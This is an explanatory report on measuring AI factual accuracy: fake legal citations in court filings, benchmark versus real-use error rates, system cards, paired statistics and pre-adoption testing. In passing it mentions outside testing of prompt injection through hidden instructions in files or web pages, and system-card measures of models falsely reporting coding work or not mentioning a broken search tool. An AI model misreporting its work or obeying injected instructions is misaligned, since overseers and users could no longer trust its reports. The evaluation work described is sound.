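- In *USA v. Burke*, a lawyer who had used Westlaw's AI tools and GPT-4.5 filed a motion with 13 false quotations from case law.
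- In *Concord v. Anthropic*, an expert cited a real article to which Claude had given a false title and authors.
- In *Flowz Digital v. Caroline Dalal*, a lawyer blamed errors on Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool whose maker had advertised citations free of hallucinations.

Evaluators can turn such failures into test questions. They can rarely use the record to compare models, because courts often don't learn which tool someone used. Twenty of the 29 entries from mid-May to June 1, 2025 don't include the tool's name.

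#### A count without a denominator

Nobody can calculate how often AI tools invent citations, because nobody knows how many citations the tools have produced or how many false ones have reached a court unnoticed.

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* gives a rough estimate of how often AI hallucinations appear in US court cases. Clio, which sells software to law firms, divides about 40 million cases filed since January 2023 by 955 documented hallucination cases and gets one per 41,000. But the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI, and the 955 include only errors that someone caught. Clio acknowledges that the true number of errors is almost certainly higher. The figure measures how often courts record such errors, so it is useful for judging the burden on courts but not the reliability of a model.

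In an experiment, researchers choose the questions and check every answer, so they have the total needed to calculate an error rate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve documents hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. These rates are compatible with one recorded case per 41,000 because many lawyers don't use these tools, many users correct errors before filing, and not every wrong answer ends up in a brief.

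The people in these cases also differ from the average user. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. They may have no access to a legal database and little experience checking citations, so the same model could cause more recorded errors among them than in a law firm.

#### Is the number falling?

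The database lists 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth as of November 23. Robert reports that Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools and doesn't think there are many cases overall.

Better models are a plausible cause of the decline, but some of it may disappear as older decisions are added to the database. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, 944 of the 2,334 cases were decided before 2026. The database had only about 712 cases in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), so more than 200 older decisions must have been added later. Similar delays could eliminate the difference between the first and third quarters of 2026.

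The errors may also be getting harder to find. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), a US appeals court wrote in February 2026 that they are now often false quotations or misstatements of law. These take longer to find than an invented case, which a clerk can detect with one search. Fewer recorded errors could therefore mean fewer actual errors, more careful lawyers, or more errors that courts miss.

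Trackers also differ in what they count. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists suspected as well as confirmed cases. Clerical errors seem to be a smaller problem. Pfefferkorn checked 117 US entries in Charlotin's database and removed two that were misfiled and one duplicate.

### Why real use and test scores differ

Evidence from use and from tests agrees on some broad trends. Astra made fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on flagged conversations and also guessed less often on AA-Omniscience. The appeals court's observation about false quotations matches HalluHard's finding that search does more to prevent invented sources than misreported ones.

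The actual rates can be far apart, even for closely related models:

| Test | Model | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Two versions of GPT-5 | A wrong answer to a question | 49% and 52% |
| ChatGPT traffic with browsing | gpt-5-main | A false claim | 9.6% |
| HalluHard legal cases with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | A cited claim that fails a source check | 35.6% |
| ChatGPT legal and regulatory prompts with browsing | GPT-5.2 Thinking | A factual error found by OpenAI's grader | Under 1% |

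The SimpleQA figures come from OpenAI's October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, while those in ChatGPT conversations are often easier. In these conversations, the model can also look things up and choose many of the claims it makes.

The two legal results are harder to reconcile, since the same model could search in both tests. HalluHard's questions are unusually difficult and its checker is strict, while OpenAI's prompts cover whatever ChatGPT users ask about law and regulation, and probably include many basic questions. These differences could explain much of the gap, but OpenAI's grader may also miss errors that HalluHard's checker catches. Running both graders on the same answers would show how much of the gap comes from grading.

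A company's instructions could also change the model's error rate, for example by telling it to answer only from the company's documents or to give short answers without caveats. Users' wording could have a similar effect when a question contains a false premise or omits a date.

Some errors go unreported because nobody notices them. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* notes that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because people learn to trust them. According to TechSpot, more than a third of British adults already trusted AI to summarize the news accurately when the EBU and BBC published their study. As trust grows, users may check fewer answers, so complaints could fall faster than errors. Developers can look for unreported errors by having people check every claim in a random sample of conversations, whether or not anyone complained. Outsiders can't do this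 for ChatGPT as a whole because they don't have the conversations.

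## How developers combine and report the evidence

A developer uses all this evidence to decide whether to release a model, then publishes part of the evidence in a system card. Two scores in the card may come from different model versions, settings or graders, so a reader has to check how the developer produced them before comparing them.

### From training to release

Testing begins while the model is still in training. Anthropic saves snapshots of a model at several points. It also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards to see what the model could do if it didn't refuse. Early tests give a developer time to fix problems, but their results may not hold for the finished model. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic ran its factual and reasoning tests on the final snapshot, but its study of the model's internal activity used an early one.

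If a developer chooses the final version of a model by comparing several late snapshots on one test, the winner's score will be partly luck. The same problem arose when companies entered many private versions on Arena. Testing the chosen snapshot on fresh questions avoids this bias.

Staff usually try the model before customers do. OpenAI required alignment tests, which check whether a model respects instructions and limits, before employees could use GPT-6 Astra. After a period of restricted use, the company made Astra more widely available to its staff as a coding agent.

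The developer also compares the new model with the previous one, which may have changed since its release. OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. That could be why GPT-5 Thinking had different error rates in two system cards. Rerunning the old model is safer. When the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, changed in August 2026, Anthropic retested two older models on the same tasks as the new one.

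Outside testers also test models before release, though Anthropic ran most of its tests itself. The research organization METR examined how far Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research, and Anthropic uses such findings in its launch decisions. For OpenAI, the security company Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in files or web pages could take control of Astra. Outside testers did less to check the factual accuracy of Anthropic's model, since the company ran the closed-book test itself, using public questions.

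Test makers may refuse to test a model. Anthropic required users of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's replies for 30 days. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

### What the system cards contain

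Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated in October 2026. The card for Gemini 3.8 Flash is closer in date to the Claude and Astra cards, so the table uses that one:

| Card | Factual accuracy and honesty | Reasoning | Missing or published elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Closed-book questions, honesty under pressure, invented file contents, questions about supplied documents, research reports | Humanity's Last Exam, ARC-AGI-1 and 2, recent mathematics and physics, coding, professional tasks | No factual error rate for users' conversations in the hallucinations section |
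| GPT-6 Astra | Conversations that users flagged, false reports about coding work, failure to mention a broken search tool, health rubrics | Science, mathematics and puzzle scores in the launch announcement | No closed-book test or error rate for ordinary conversations in the hallucinations section |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Hallucinations named as a limitation | A table of benchmark results | Test methods on a separate web page |

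Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) warns that the model may hallucinate, as foundation models generally do. This warning applies to every model in the table, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them. The company's reasoning tests are more specific. *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, for example, gives results on Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2.

Anthropic and OpenAI measure different things when they test for factual errors. Anthropic's main figure is a net score on closed-book questions, while OpenAI's is the share of replies with an error in conversations that had already produced one. Readers therefore can't tell from the two system cards which model makes fewer factual errors. An outside test that covers both models, such as AA-Omniscience, is a better basis for comparing them, at least for answers from memory.

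Even when developers use the same test, the score they choose to report matters. The Legal Agent Benchmark gives a model a set of documents and asks for a piece of legal work, which a grader checks against a rubric with a median of 56 criteria. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the criteria, but met all of them on only 19.1% of the tasks. The higher figure might matter to a firm whose lawyers will finish every draft, but the lower one is more relevant to a firm that hopes to send the work out unchecked, although some missed criteria may be minor.

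The grader and the format of the documents can also change a score by more than the gap between two models. DRACO grades research reports using rubrics that cover factual accuracy and citations. Its developers found that changing the model used as the grader could shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing how the systems ranked. OfficeQA Pro consists of questions about historical US Treasury documents. Claude Mythos 5 scored 67.1% when Anthropic supplied extracted text. Fable 5, the version with safeguards, scored 57.9% in a test by the data company Databricks in which the model had to read the pages as images.

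### A corrected health score

On September 22, 2026, 19 days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the earlier tests. OpenAI didn't explain the mistake in the change log. Astra's HealthBench Professional score was 63.4 in the launch announcement and is 64.7 in the corrected card. GPT-5.6 Sol's score is 60.5 in both, so 63.4 is probably Astra's uncorrected score. If so, the mistake reduced Astra's reported improvement over Sol from 4.2 points to 2.9.

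The correction made Astra look better. A developer has more reason to investigate a disappointing score than a flattering one, so mistakes that raise a score may be more likely to go uncorrected. Publishing the test code and the individual replies would let outsiders look for errors in either direction.

Comparisons across companies are less settled still. These are scores on HealthBench Professional after the length adjustment:

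| Model | OpenAI's launch announcement | The developer's own card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 | 64.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 | 63.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4 | 59.8 |

Anthropic's figures for its own models are 2.4 to 4.0 points higher than OpenAI's. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader, which could explain part of the difference, as could the models' settings. Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 5.3 points in the announcement and by 2.6 in the two cards. Before the length adjustment, Fable 5.1 leads in the cards, 74.2 to 68.2.

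System cards now change often enough that a quotation from one needs a date. The Astra card's change log had six entries by the end of its first month. Anthropic also revised the Fable 5 card after changing some of the model's safeguards.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

A new model often scores only a point or two above the old one. Whether that gain is judged statistically significant depends on how the developer does the calculation.

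Suppose that two models answer the same 1,000 questions, and the old one gets 80% right and the new one 82% (the numbers are invented). If the developer treats the two scores as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 1,000) = 1.75 points.

The 95% interval for the gain runs from −1.4 to 5.4 points. It includes zero, so the gain is not statistically significant.

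This calculation ignores the fact that both models faced the same questions, most of which were easy for both or hard for both:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 770 | 30 | 800 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The models had the same result on 920 questions, which can't show which model is better. On the other 80, the new model won 50 and the old model 30. A paired comparison, which Miller recommends, looks at the difference on each question. Its standard error is

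√([(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n),

where b is the number of questions that only the new model got right, c the number that only the old one got right, and n the total. Here that is √((0.08 − 0.0004) / 1,000), or 0.89 points. The interval now runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points, so the same 2-point gain is significant.

Pairing helps because the models tend to get the same questions right. If their errors had been unrelated, the models would have disagreed on about 308 questions instead of 80, and the paired standard error would also have been 1.75 points.

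The table also shows that the new model failed 30 questions that the old one answered correctly, so a customer whose work resembles those questions may find the upgrade worse.

#### Grouped questions

A paired comparison still has to account for questions that share a document, for example when 1,000 questions come from 100 documents, ten from each.

Even a weak link between questions on the same document can change the conclusion. If the differences within a document have a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. The standard error rises from 0.89 to 1.23 points, and the interval runs from −0.4 to 4.4, so the gain is no longer significant. To allow for this, the developer should add up the differences for each document and measure how much those totals vary between documents.

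#### Repeated runs

If two models each answer every question five times, the developer should average each model's five results for a question before subtracting one model's average from the other's. Running a 1,000-question test five times produces 5,000 answers per model but doesn't add any questions.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 command-line tasks. Anthropic ran each one 10 or 15 times, for 660 or 990 attempts per model, and reports standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points. The formula for independent questions gives matching figures if every attempt is counted as a separate question. The reported standard errors therefore probably understate how much the scores would change with a different set of 66 tasks.

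Anthropic reports standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points on a similar test of 70 scientific tasks. It says most of this uncertainty came from the choice of tasks, because a given model solved two thirds of them either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. Counting every attempt separately would have given standard errors of less than 2 points, so Anthropic can't have calculated them that way.

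NIST has proposed a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty along with each language model's performance. In many cases it measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Like the paired comparison, it requires the result for every question, so developers who want outsiders to check a small gain have to publish those results as well as the overall percentages in a system card.

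### How safeguards change a score

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, scored 55.8%. The safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. When a classifier blocks a request, an older Claude model may answer instead, or the user may get no answer.

Evaluators have to decide how to count questions that a model refuses to answer. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and the score on GPQA Diamond was 93.18%. With refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.56%, and Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The two scores differ by about 75 of the 198 questions, all of which Opus 4.8 had answered correctly.

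The higher figure includes another model's answers, and the lower one includes refusals marked as wrong, so neither measures Fable 5's own knowledge of science.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives both kinds of score for the later model:

| Test | Fallback answers count | Fallback answers count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% |
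| Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% |
| SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

The overall index hardly changes, but the score on SRE Bench falls by more than half. An older model helped with 195 of that test's 262 tasks. The percentages imply that Fable 5.1 succeeded on 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone (42%), and that 32 of the 195 tasks with help succeeded (16%). This doesn't prove the older models were worse, because the blocked tasks may have been harder.

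Evaluators can't always tell from an answer which model wrote it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, not in the answer. An evaluator who didn't search the logs could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

Comparisons within a card can mix results obtained with safeguards on and off. On Toolathlon, a test of office and web tasks, Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on and the older Claude models with theirs off. Fable 5.1 scored 77.8%, and Opus 5 scored 80.6%. The safeguards affected 15 of Fable 5.1's 324 attempts (4.6%), which could account for the whole 2.8-point gap.

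Safeguards can also change after release. Vals AI tested Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, but Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes blocked biology requests going to Opus 5. A customer's results can therefore change even if Fable 5 stays the same.

### Is there a score that would stop a release?

No leading developer appears to have announced in advance a minimum factual-accuracy score for release. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1 despite its lower honesty rate.

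Developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

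Reaching a threshold doesn't necessarily stop a release. Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access. OpenAI released the model after strengthening its protections, as the threshold required.

Applying these thresholds takes judgment because they describe abilities rather than scores. In one test, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 ran a simulated influence campaign and scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the people being influenced were simulated. Those objections are fair, but they also show how much discretion developers have in interpreting their own results.

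A single accuracy threshold would be hard to choose, because the tolerable error rate depends on the use and a model can make fewer errors by declining to answer more often. I think these difficulties justify avoiding a universal threshold, but they don't justify having no rule.

A developer could instead promise that a new model won't be much worse than the old one on a fixed set of questions. Suppose the rule allows accuracy to fall by at most 1 percentage point, and the whole 95% interval for the change must stay above −1. In the invented example, the new model passes on the paired comparison, where the interval starts at 0.3, and after the adjustment for grouped questions, where it starts at −0.4. It fails if the developer treats the scores as separate samples, because the interval then starts at −1.4. The rule would also need a matching limit on wrong answers, since a model can gain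 accuracy by guessing more.

### Official guidance

Most official guidance on testing language models is voluntary, and none of the main documents sets a minimum score for factual accuracy:

| Document | Main audience | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's draft on automated benchmarks (AI 800-2) | Developers, outside evaluators and organizations that adopt AI | Voluntary |
| US guidance on model risk (SR 26-2) | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Not enforceable, and excludes generative AI |
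| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of general-purpose models | Voluntary, but it supports a binding law |

NIST's January 2026 draft groups its advice into three stages: defining the aim and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers drew on their work on the reliability of AI agents to argue that accuracy alone is not enough.

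NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) also covers a different kind of evidence, uplift, meaning how much AI improves what people can do. It is a draft and is open for comment until February 22, 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term US agencies now use for AI. The international best-practice document from NAAIMES covers how to run evaluations, but not how to build them or interpret the results.

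#### Banks

For 15 years, the main US guidance on validating banks' models was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it in April 2026 with SR 26-2, which divides validation into three parts:

- Conceptual soundness: whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense.
- Outcomes analysis: whether its outputs match what later happened.
- Ongoing monitoring: whether it still works as customers, products and markets change.

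The guidance recommends that capable, independent experts challenge a model and have enough standing to get it changed. Supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but regulators can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, but regulators still expect banks to choose suitable controls for them. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) describes the regulators' plan to ask for information on both. A framework from the OCC (2026), the federal regulator of national banks, sets out how examiners should assess banks' use of AI and has sections on testing, performance monitoring and outside suppliers.

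State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own version of the federal framework. Their umbrella group published questions, lists of documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Neither version is addressed to the companies that develop the models.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, including American companies. It requires technical documentation, and developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and a developer that doesn't sign it must still meet the Act's requirements by other means.

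The code's safety chapter focuses on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI, and puts much less emphasis on ordinary factual mistakes. Anthropic uses one framework to comply with both the code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and hires outside evaluators under it. These rules help explain why system cards cover dangerous capabilities in such detail, though developers had published similar tests before the rules applied.

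### Testing a model before adopting it

An organization that buys access to a model can't inspect its training data or rerun the developer's private tests. The Federal Reserve advises banks in this situation to check that the product is accurate and suits its purpose, even if the supplier keeps its code and data secret. Banks should normally do this before first use, but if the need is urgent, they can start earlier with limits on use and closer monitoring. This advice is also useful well beyond banking.

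Suppose a travel insurer wants a model to draft replies to customers who ask whether their policy covers a loss. The insurer could plan the test like this:

| Step | What the insurer does |
|---|---|
| Define a serious error | Telling a customer that a loss is covered when it isn't, or the reverse |
| Choose the cases | 300 enquiries at random from the past year, plus 100 known to be difficult |
| Establish the answers | Two claims handlers decide each case separately, and a third settles disagreements |
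| Test the real product | Use the same prompt, policy documents, model version, effort setting and safeguards that staff will have |
| Grade the drafts | Handlers check the decision, the policy clause it cites and any unsupported statement |
| Check consistency | Run 50 of the enquiries five times each |
| Compare with current practice | Mix in past replies by staff, without labels, and grade them in the same way |

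At ten minutes a case, the two handlers would need about 133 hours to establish the answers. The insurer should report the random and difficult cases separately, because it can estimate the error rate in ordinary work only from the random ones. It should also remove from the test any case it used to write the prompt.

The insurer has to set its limit before it sees the results. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of drafts contain a serious error. The number of errors in the 300 random cases then decides the matter:

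| Serious errors in 300 cases | Highest plausible error rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | Pass |
| 1 | 1.6% | Pass |
| 2 | 2.1% | Fail |

A test with this few cases can protect customers from a bad model, but it will also reject many good ones. A model with a true error rate of 1%, well within the limit, would pass only about 20% of the time, because 300 cases would usually contain more than one error. With 1,000 cases, the insurer could allow 12 errors, and the same model would pass about 79% of the time.

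If the model passes, staff can review every draft for the first month and record what they change. After that, they might check 50 random drafts a week in full, including those that nobody complained about. The insurer should keep the 400 test cases private and rerun them whenever the supplier changes the model or its safeguards, or the insurer changes its own prompt. It should also update the reference answers when its policies change, or the model will lose points for giving up-to-date answers.
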